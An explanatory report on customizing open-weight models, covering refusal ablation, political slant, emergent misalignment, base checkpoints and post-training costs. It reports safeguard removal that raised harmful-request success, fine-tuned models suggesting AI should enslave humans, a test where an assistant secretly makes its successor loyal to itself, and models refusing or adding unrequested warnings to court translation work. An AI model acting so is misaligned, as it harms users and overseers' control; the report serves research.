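Nvidia's model rarely refused even before the edit, which mainly made it more agreeable. Its chance of saying yes rose from 22% to 51% when it was asked in Traditional Chinese characters whether Taiwan is a country, and from 42% to 60% when it was asked whether Taiwan is part of the PRC.

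Qwen changed more. The original model refused in 23 of its 27 answers to open questions about 1989, while the edited model never refused. On statements about 1989, its score rose from about zero to between +0.42 and +0.67, because it now distinguished the claim that the army fired on civilians from its denial. The refusals had apparently been hiding information already in the model. But the edited model still had a 77% to 98% probability, depending on the script, of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the PRC. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, or something similar, in 115 of 243 open answers, down from 166, and it kept using Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 as if they were its own.

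The choice of characters mattered more than the edit. The original Nvidia model gave the sentence "Taiwan is part of the PRC" a 91% chance of being true in Simplified characters and 6% in Traditional ones. Ko examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that Simplified text about Taiwan used the PRC's terms 3.7 times as often. If the slant comes from pretraining text, as this suggests, there is no reason to expect an edit aimed at refusals to remove it. A four-sentence instruction placed before the questions had a far larger effect, raising the edited Qwen above +0.9 in all three versions.

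As a member of Taiwan's parliament, Ko has a stake in the subject, but he publishes the wording of the items and the scoring rule. A bigger limitation is that he tested versions compressed to about 2 bits per weight, with their reasoning switched off. The numbers could be higher or lower with reasoning on.

Refusal ablation may also have fewer refusals to remove in future. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift, in models that handle images as well as text, from declining sensitive questions to answering them in the state's terms.

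### What the edit costs

Refusal ablation also seems to leave much of a model's moral commentary in place. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) examines the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose clerks use open-weight models to translate and summarise rulings. Many rulings describe sexual violence, and some models decline the job or add a warning that the material is disturbing. Refusal ablation cut refusals by Llama 3.3 70B from 6.8% to zero, but warnings only fell from 7.9% to 5.1%.

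The edit lowered the model's general knowledge score by 0.7 points, from 81.3, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, by 7.1 points, from 71.5. It also raised the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 14.5% to 55.5%. This is a large loss of protection for an edit meant to help clerks translate court rulings. The court could have halved refusals with a one-sentence instruction telling the model where it was working.

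Other side effects are harder to anticipate. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models predict whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall each week for 18 weeks, making each prediction five times. The original models never refused this task, so any difference after the edit had to be a side effect. The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. When asked to argue against their own predictions, both edited models used fewer words of doubt than the originals, with Qwen's rate falling from 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 words. Qwen's stated confidence rose, while Gemma's fell slightly. None of the models, original or edited, could predict the market.

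Neither the Llama model nor Fafuła's Qwen was a reasoning model, so the size of these losses in one is uncertain.

### Emergent misalignment

Refusal ablation leaves most of a model's character in place, but fine-tuning can change far more of it than the customizer intended. In an extreme case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose example answers contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the model then wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, as intended. But it also gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for instance, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

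*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. A teacher may show students a flawed program, but an assistant that puts the same flaw into a customer's software without disclosing it is acting in bad faith. These results suggest that the model learned what sort of character would give such answers.

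Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared models' internal activity before and after the training and identified several features linked to misaligned characters, the most influential of which was a "toxic persona". They also produced the effect in reasoning models by reinforcement learning, so a model that has been through heavy RL can still develop it.

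Researchers still dispute how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions chosen after the original researchers had seen interesting answers. On the 48 questions the original researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two. The effect appeared in both runs for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and in one run for three other models. Larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67), so customizing the most capable models may carry more risk.

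The choice of data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which training on insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, while a medical dataset made it misaligned about 42% of the time. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often showed very different mixtures of these behaviours. They also warn that a loss of ability can register as misalignment on the usual tests.

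A customizer can reduce the danger by stopping training early. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, models learned most of the coding task before their character changed. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no measurable misalignment. Early stopping avoided misalignment in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. It may help less with value customization, where the training is meant to change the model's character and the side effects may appear along with the intended change. For example, a political group that trains a model on its members' wittiest put-downs might get a model that is contemptuous about everything.

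The same experiments suggest that character is easy to change. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with a few hundred benign examples. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) scored models on moral foundations, a set of concerns from psychology that includes care and authority. The average score moved from −0.319 to 0.004 after misalignment training and back to −0.238 after realignment, recovering about three quarters of the shift. The effects on particular moral attitudes were hard to guess from the subject of the training data. The average for authority barely changed, but the score was −0.113 after training on trivia and +0.052 after training on code.

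The kind of text used for retraining also affects the result. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same documents did. If this carries over to benign values, a Catholic school would change its model's character more by training it on questions and answers based on the catechism than on the catechism itself.

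But a villain is an easy character to teach, because fiction and internet forums are full of them. According to Vetter and colleagues, the leading explanation is that fine-tuning amplifies characters the model learned in pretraining. The model probably already knows mainstream religious and political outlooks too. It may not have learned the ethics of a small community with few published texts, in which case a few hundred examples would have to teach that outlook as well as amplify it.

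### Do the reasoning and the answer change together?

The original DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not always match its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 99 heavily censored topics and found that, in nearly all of them, the reasoning mentioned more of the sensitive keywords than the final answer did. On other questions, the political bias also appeared in the reasoning. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a passage of R1's reasoning that includes a reminder to convey the One China principle accurately in the answer. Retraining on new answers alone might have been enough for the first kind of question, but the second kind also needed new reasoning. That is presumably one reason Perplexity wrote both.

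*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning matched its answers after fine-tuning. The researchers trained versions of a Qwen reasoning model on data with different shares of harmful examples. They asked each version questions about its self-interest and used the same classifier to judge the end of its reasoning and the answer that followed.

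| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning aligned | Answer aligned | Aligned reasoning, misaligned answer | Misaligned reasoning, aligned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 6 of 350 | 4 of 350 |
| 75% | 94.8% | 95.1% | 5 of 349 | 6 of 349 |
| 100% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 22 of 335 | 5 of 335 |

Even in the last row, the reasoning and the answer agreed in 92% of replies. Where they disagreed, the answer had usually shifted while the reasoning still sounded like the old model. The researchers had validated their classifier only on answers, so the figures for reasoning are rough. They also cite an earlier study that found the reverse, in which a model often reached a misaligned position in its reasoning and then gave an acceptable answer. A customizer who reads only the reasoning or only the answers could therefore be misled.

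Including reasoning in the training examples may help, but not reliably. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that behave well in ordinary use but badly when a prompt resembles their training context. When the prompt repeated an instruction used to produce the training examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time. Adding chains of thought to the examples cut that to 3.1%. The same change did not lower the rate for Qwen3-32B, which was 17.0% with the added reasoning and 15% to 16% without it. The researchers ran the Qwen test with reasoning switched off, so the result applies only to the model's direct answers.

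## Does it matter whether developers release the base checkpoint?

Perplexity retrained a finished assistant, so it was working against choices DeepSeek had already trained in. A customizer can instead build a new assistant from the base checkpoint, which is saved before post-training. This is possible only if the developer publishes the base checkpoint, and several of the largest recent releases did not include one.

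### Two starting points

Someone who retrains a finished assistant doesn't have to teach it reasoning, tool use or a conversational manner. The new examples only have to cover what should change, and Perplexity used 40,000 of them to make R1 1776. But the retrained model also keeps whatever the person didn't think to change, such as a cheerful persona or a slant on subjects the examples never mention. Some of the old behaviour may also come back, as it did when Perplexity compressed R1 1776.

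A base checkpoint has much less of an assistant's character to overwrite, but it can't reliably answer questions. The customizer has to teach it to hold a conversation, follow instructions, reason at length and, if they want this, decline dangerous requests. They also lose any skill the developer added through reinforcement learning, unless they can recreate it.

Full training needs the same amount of memory whether the customizer starts from the base checkpoint or the finished assistant. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 25.6 terabytes, or 320 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. The starting point affects how long the customizer has to rent them. A small change to a finished assistant may also need only a LoRA add-on, while building an assistant from the base checkpoint probably requires full training.

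### Which releases include one

The table covers the largest model in each release. "None listed" means that the model's page offers only post-trained weights.

| Release | Year | Largest model (parameters) | Base checkpoint at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 235 billion | No, only at smaller sizes |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | Yes |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | 120 billion | No |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 32 billion | Yes |
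| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 billion | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 397 billion | None listed |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | None listed |
| Qwen3.8 | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | None listed |

Three of the five releases from 2025 included a full-size base checkpoint, compared with one of the four from 2026. This is weak evidence of a trend, since two of the 2026 releases came from Alibaba, which had already withheld its largest base checkpoint in 2025. It is unconfirmed whether GLM-5, Mistral Large 4, Amazon's Ergo and Inkling came with full-size base checkpoints, and those four models could reverse the comparison.

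Moonshot's practice has changed most clearly. The Hugging Face page for *Kimi K2* includes a one-trillion-parameter base checkpoint from July 2025, whereas the model card for *Kimi K3* describes only one model, which always reasons before answering. DeepSeek, however, published base checkpoints for both sizes of V4, and the larger one is the biggest in the table.

### Hermes 4

Nous Research is a company that builds assistants on other developers' weights. Its *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of reasoning models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The smallest started from the base checkpoint of Qwen3 14B. The other two started from Meta's Llama 3.1, though the report doesn't specify whether from the base or the assistant version.

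The team used about 5 million examples (19 billion tokens), 125 times as many examples as Perplexity used. About 3.5 million contained reasoning. To make many of the others, the team used software to rewrite a web passage as another kind of document (for example, an encyclopedia article as a rap song). One model then wrote a task inspired by the result, a second answered it, and a third judged the answer. For tasks with checkable results, the team generated many attempts and kept the ones that passed about a thousand automatic checkers. It then trained a model to imitate all these examples, without reinforcement learning.

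Training ran on 192 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. The 405-billion-parameter model took 71,616 accelerator-hours, or about 16 days, and the 14-billion-parameter model took 4,454, or just under one day. At the November 2026 price of $5.45 per accelerator-hour, those runs would cost about $390,000 and $24,000. These figures exclude the costs of staff, failed runs and data generation.

The 14-billion-parameter model also needed a fix, because it reached its length limit while still reasoning on 60% of its attempts at a programming test. The team gave it a second round of training that taught it to stop after 30,000 tokens. This nearly eliminated the overruns and raised its score from 28.6% to 42.5%.

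Alibaba built its own assistant from Qwen3 14B, so comparing that assistant with Hermes 4 14B gives a rough idea of what a customizer loses by replacing a developer's post-training. Nous ran all of these tests, with both models in reasoning mode.

| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Alibaba's Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 60.2 | 62.0 |
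| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 46.8 | 68.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 42.5 | 61.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 74.8 | 91.6 |
| Emotional intelligence (EQBench3) | 77.2 | 74.8 |
| Willingness to answer (RefusalBench) | 74.3 | 42.2 |

The two versions score almost the same on knowledge tests, as one would expect if models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. The Nous version scores around 20 points lower on mathematics and programming. The largest Hermes model came closer to the best open models of its time, scoring 78.1 on the same mathematics test, compared with 83.1 for DeepSeek's updated R1.

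RefusalBench, Nous's own test, has 166 prompts in 32 categories that commercial models usually decline, and another model judges whether each answer is a refusal. Refusals earn credit in three categories (harm to minors, trafficking and exploitation, and suicide and self-harm) and lose it in the others. The 405-billion-parameter Hermes scored 57.1 when reasoning and 43.2 when answering directly, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 5.6. Because a single score covers all the categories, it doesn't distinguish a model that discusses contested subjects freely from one that has lost its hazard safeguards.

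Nous calls the models "neutrally-aligned", but the report has no scores for moral or political positions. It relies on sample conversations, in which Hermes stayed in character during role-play, added fewer disclaimers than other models and hedged less on politics. An instruction to stop flattering the user changed its reasoning as well as its tone. When the team replaced the label "assistant" in the conversation format with "me" and added a suitable instruction, Hermes often took on the persona of a peer. Nous seems to have built an assistant that readily adopts the character it is given. That may suit a novelist, but a seminary would have more work to do if it wanted a model with stable convictions.

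Hermes may also have picked up values from DeepSeek-R1 and its update, which wrote some of the reasoning and answers in the training data. Much of that material concerned code and other technical tasks, so it may have carried little of R1's politics. But anyone who trains a base checkpoint on examples written by another model risks importing the values they hoped to avoid.

### What a base checkpoint already contains

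Pretraining text has a political slant, as Ko found in Chinese web pages about Taiwan. A customizer who starts from a base checkpoint trained on such pages avoids the developer's post-training but still inherits the slant of the pages.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also blurred. Developers now often end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which uses smaller amounts of higher-quality data. That data can include instructions, conversations and worked reasoning, as it does in Ai2's Olmo 3. Alibaba's Qwen team describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as a "pre-trained only model", but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training" on the same model card. On the model's Hugging Face page, someone planning to build their own assistant asked the team whether the checkpoint had seen chat data, preference training or safety training. Without an answer, a customizer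 can't tell which of the model's habits came from web text and which came from Alibaba.

Developers can also deliberately shape values in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the last two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's, and included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

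The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not those in the second.

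| Pretraining text | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The researchers suggest that a model trained without text about such dilemmas lacks information about what is at stake in them, while the added documents often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

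The effect survived post-training. All four models went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training on 270,000 pairs. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Some of a developer's choices may therefore persist after a customizer trains the base checkpoint on millions of new examples. Even the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI did better after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away.

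Customizers can use the same technique without pretraining a model. When Tice and colleagues added the good documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout pretraining. A full run took about 20,000 H100-hours. If training time scales with the number of tokens, the extra billion would take about 36 H100-hours, or around $100 at $2.74 an hour. The later assistant training would cost more. Average scores on seven skills tests fell slightly in the models given good documents, from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

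A religious publisher could try this by commissioning stories and articles about an assistant that reasons from within the publisher's tradition. But the experiment tested how an AI behaves towards its developers and users, and the method's effect on a model's views about marriage or Taiwan is unknown. The models were small, the test offered only two choices per question, and none of the models went through the heavy reinforcement learning that recent reasoning models receive. Another reason for caution is that Vetter and colleagues found that ordinary documents did not reliably change a model's character, although their documents were not about how an AI behaves.

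### Working back from gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 only as finished reasoning models. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* reports that less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published a version of the smaller model that no longer reasoned before answering. It continued text freely, as a base checkpoint does, and was less constrained in what it would write. The model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, calls it both a base model and a "research prototype".

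Morris's version is a base model in the sense that it continues any kind of text, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it matches the weights the company had before post-training, because they don't have those weights to compare it with. Training an assistant to imitate ordinary text could leave much of what it learned in post-training in place but unused. Further training might then bring it back, which would matter to someone who wanted a model free of its original post-training, though probably not to someone who wanted one for writing fiction.

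### Reasons to withhold and reasons to want one

A base checkpoint has few or no trained refusals, so a developer that publishes one releases a model without that safeguard. This matters less if the developer also publishes the finished model, because refusal ablation can already remove that model's refusals. If the developer instead filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data, the base checkpoint also lacks the knowledge in that text.

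Commercial motives probably matter more. With the base checkpoint, a competitor can skip the most expensive stage of development and sell its own assistant. A base checkpoint may also reproduce memorised training text more readily, which could interest copyright holders. Few people use very large base checkpoints. The Hugging Face page for *Kimi K2* shows 4,700 downloads for the base checkpoint and 220,000 for the reasoning version.

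Some developers advertise their base checkpoints to people who want to customize models. Mistral described the Mistral Large 3 base checkpoint as "ideal for custom post-training processes". Base checkpoints are also useful to researchers, because comparing one with the finished assistant is the most direct way to find out which values came from which stage of training.

For a school or a small publisher, a finished assistant is usually the better starting point even when a base checkpoint is available. Nous had millions of examples and a cluster of 192 accelerators, and its 14-billion-parameter model was still much worse than Alibaba's at mathematics and programming. Unreleased base checkpoints matter more to a government or a well-funded company that wants to decide an assistant's whole character and can pay for the post-training. It can still start from DeepSeek V4 Pro's base checkpoint,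 but if it prefers Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8, it has to start from the assistant Moonshot or Alibaba made.

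## How far do open recipes and tools lower the cost and skill needed?

A customizer with a suitable base checkpoint still has to turn it into an assistant, and few organisations have experience doing that well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training Ai2's Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 also released the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, so a community can follow the recipe from the beginning or start partway through.

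### The Olmo 3 recipe

Ai2 pretrained the larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens, then midtrained it and trained it on long documents. Anyone can check what assistant-like text the midtraining data contains, which is not possible with Qwen3.5.

Ai2 began post-training the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, with SFT on about 2.25 million examples. It took many of the prompts from public collections and used other models to generate the reasoning and answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated much of the mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the chat and safety conversations. Ai2 then deleted examples that were incomplete or repetitive, or whose reasoning reflected too many "Chinese political values". The political filter is a value judgement, and a community would write its own. The community could keep most of the remaining data, since mathematics, science and code make up 72% of the examples.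 General chat and safety together make up 7.5%, or about 170,000 conversations.

The next stage was preference training with DPO on 200,000 pairs of answers. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, imitating the preferred answers lowered the average test score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The model had apparently learned all it could from copying Qwen, but it could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers. Ai2's pairs differ in reasoning quality, but a community would need pairs that differ in values, as *Value Drifts* also found.

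For RL, Ai2 used a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts. Programs check the mathematics, run the code and verify that answers follow instructions about format. For the remaining fifth of the prompts, mostly general conversation, a judge model, Qwen3 32B, scores each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. The judge's scoring therefore affects how Olmo answers. A community could give the judge new instructions or replace it.

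| Stage | What Ai2 used | Where a community could insert its values |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens of selected text | Documents about an assistant with the community's outlook |
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | Chat and safety answers, and the filters |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | Pairs whose answers differ in values |
| RL | 105,000 prompts | The judge's instructions |

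Later training stages may change values inserted early. After the first release, Ai2 continued the RL run for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think. The model's score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although none of the prompt collections focused specifically on safety. Its score on a test of conversation quality fell from 74.2 to 69.1. A community that inserts its values during SFT should therefore test for them again after RL.

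Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 accelerators, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Post-training took only nine of those days. The table shows the cost of the main post-training runs at $2.74 per accelerator-hour, the October 2026 price for completed rentals.

| Run | H100-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one learning rate | 9,216 | $25,000 |
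| SFT, all four learning rates that Ai2 tried | 36,864 | $101,000 |
| Preference training, one job | up to 1,152 | $3,200 |
| First RL run, 5 days | 26,880 | $74,000 |
| Extra RL for Olmo 3.1, 21 days | 112,896 | $309,000 |

One run of each stage, without the extra RL, would cost about $102,000. Ai2 spent more because it had to search for good settings, and it had developed the recipe on smaller models first. Someone who starts from the same base checkpoint and changes only a small part of the data can probably reuse the published settings, which may save more money than the free data does.

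*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what a model was trained on, reused parts of the recipe to rerun SFT, DPO and RL for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3. It started DPO and RL from Ai2's intermediate checkpoints and needed only eight accelerators for DPO. In October 2026 Ai2 also released Olmo-core 3, training software for large mixture-of-experts models, the design that Kimi K3 uses.

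### Training values without an answer key

A community can write down its principles and have a model do the grading. Suppose a Confucian academy writes ten principles about family duty and public office. The model in training writes eight answers to each question, and a second model grades them against the principles. The academy pairs the best answer with the worst and trains on the pairs with DPO, which minimises

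−log σ( β [ log π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π₀(y₋) ] )

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before this stage. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49.

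This saves the academy from writing thousands of example answers. But a grader that treats filial duty as plain obedience will reject an answer in which a son respectfully argues with his father, and the academy may not notice until it reads the pairs.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method that AI companies use to shape an assistant's character. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. Most are styles, such as sarcastic or poetic, but three concern ethics more directly: a loving persona, one that puts the flourishing of humanity first, and a deliberately malicious one.

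Their method has no grading step. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote the preferred answers while playing the character described in the constitution, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones without seeing the constitution. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO, then had it write 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and fine-tuned it on those. They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, training only LoRA adapters.

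To test whether the personas persisted, they took 500 prompts, added instructions to drop any role-play, and trained a classifier to recognise the persona in each answer. On average, the classifier recognised the trained personas more reliably than personas produced by a prompt or by inference-time steering. In a second test, the original model answered a question and the retrained model took over when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Leaving out the second stage of training, the reflections and conversations, lowered the score to 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

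The researchers also ranked about 150 traits by how strongly each model preferred to express them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. This suggests that one document can give different models a similar character. A community could then reuse its constitution each time a better model comes out, though it would have to pay for the training again.

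It is less clear whether this applies to moral or political values. In the researchers' example, a user asked where to buy steroids, and the personas discouraged the purchase in different tones. The researchers describe the change as one of manner more than content. No persona represented a religion or a political tradition. GLM-4.5-Air also judged some of the results after writing the training answers, which may have made the method look better than it is.

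The models seemed to keep their skills. Llama's general knowledge score fell from 67.4 to 64.1 with the flourishing persona and to 65.3 with the loving one, while Qwen's barely changed. But all five skills tests were multiple choice, and Joshi and colleagues found that retraining harms models most on tasks where they have to write their own answers. None of the three models was a reasoning model. The persistence tests also did not include further retraining or compression, which brought back some of R1 1776's old refusals.

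### When a small add-on is enough

Maiya and colleagues could work cheaply because LoRA trains relatively few numbers. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, keeping W frozen and training only the two thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. *Open Character Training* used a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 64, so B and A would together contain 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many as W.

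In September 2025 John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published an influential study of when such an add-on does as well as full training. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the study, reports that LoRA can match full training with about 67% of the computation if the settings are right. A reader's notes with the same title, *LoRA Without Regret*, list the main conditions:

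- The dataset is small or medium-sized, or the method is RL.
- The add-ons cover all of the model's layers, including the large feedforward ones.
- The learning rate is about ten times the best one for full training.
- The batches are not too large.

RL suits LoRA because it gives the model so little information that even a small add-on can store it. In SFT, the model learns from every token of an example answer, but an RL attempt marked right or wrong supplies at most one bit. A run of 200 batches with 1,024 attempts each therefore supplies at most 204,800 bits, or about 26 kilobytes.

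The finding has held up in at least one independent test. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full training on Qwen3-4B in both SFT and RL when data were scarce, with the same tenfold difference in learning rates, though both the model and the dataset were small. kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* also identifies the amount of information in the training signal as the limit. LoRA is therefore well suited to teaching a model an ethical outlook from a few thousand examples, but not to rebuilding an assistant from billions of tokens.

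### Software and rented training

In RL, one set of accelerators generates attempts, another updates the weights, and the new weights have to get back to the first set before its attempts are out of date. Libraries such as verl, TRL and prime-rl handle this coordination. When the company Prime Intellect introduced prime-rl in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), verl and TRL alternated between generating and training, while prime-rl did both at once on separate machines. Such engineering can matter as much as the price of accelerators. With better software, Ai2 cut the RL run for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 15 days to 6.

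Prime Intellect also runs a public collection of environments, so users can download mathematics problems or coding tasks that come with a way to score them. Users still have to choose the settings and notice when a run is going wrong. To change a model's values, they also have to write the scoring themselves.

People who want to customize a model without managing accelerators can use a hosted training service. Thinking Machines Lab sells one called Tinker, which a commentator's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) describes as a programming interface for training LoRA add-ons. The company supplies the machines, which removes most of the hardware work. The service is for researchers and developers, who still have to program because they supply the training program as well as the data.

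It also gives another company some say over the project. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, the company may monitor customers' data, suspend access for breaches and withdraw models at any time. The terms forbid promoting hatred, violence or harm, and any use that may be "harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)". A mosque or a socialist party would have to trust the company's idea of what is objectionable. But the company promises not to train its own models on customers' data, and customers may download the weights of many models they have modified and continue elsewhere. The company's own models come with extra conditions, which its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, also applies to modified versions.

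### INTELLECT-3 and the price of a serious re-alignment

With good software and a large cluster, an outside group can redo all of a large model's post-training. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect gave entirely new post-training to the base checkpoint of GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. The work took two months on 512 H200 accelerators, including trial runs.

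The team began with SFT on 217 billion tokens (about 6 million examples), more than eleven times as many as Nous Research used for Hermes 4. DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 update generated the reasoning in the main datasets. A second, smaller round trained the model to use tools and work through long tasks. The RL stage covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software engineering. Each RL step used 256 prompts with 16 attempts each and took about 25 minutes on 480 accelerators, nearly three quarters of which only generated attempts. At the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, each step would cost about $550.

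Senghaas and colleagues compared the result with the assistant that Z.ai had built from the same base checkpoint.

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 81.9 | 73.9 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 14.6 | 13.3 |

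Unlike Hermes 4 14B, INTELLECT-3 scored higher than the original developer's own assistant, so replacing a developer's post-training doesn't have to make a model less capable. Its scores were still rising when the RL run ended. But the tests covered the kinds of task the team trained for, and they don't show whether INTELLECT-3 is as good as Z.ai's version at everything else. The team also wasn't trying to change the model's values, so a community that wanted to do so would have to add that training.

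Two months on 512 accelerators is at most about 737,000 accelerator-hours, which would cost $2.0 million at $2.74 an hour. H200s are newer than H100s and usually cost more. At $5.45 an hour, the November 2026 median for the newest chips, the total would be $4.0 million. Adding moral questions to the RL stage would raise the cost only slightly, because the answers are short compared with attempts that can run to 65,000 tokens. Most of the money in a serious re-alignment would therefore go towards keeping the model good at mathematics and code.

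A model that used as many parameters per token as Kimi K3 would need about nine times as much computation as INTELLECT-3 for the same amount of training, which would probably cost very roughly $17 million to $35 million. A national government could afford that, and a large church might be able to afford what INTELLECT-3 cost.

### Can an AI agent do the work?

The skill needed may fall faster than the cost. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a small base checkpoint, a target test and ten hours on one H100, with no starter code or data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 found a dataset, started a training job that was too long, cut the data by 90% to shorten it, and fixed a missing file. It raised Gemma 3 4B's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3% for $4.62 in model fees, plus up to $30 in GPU time.

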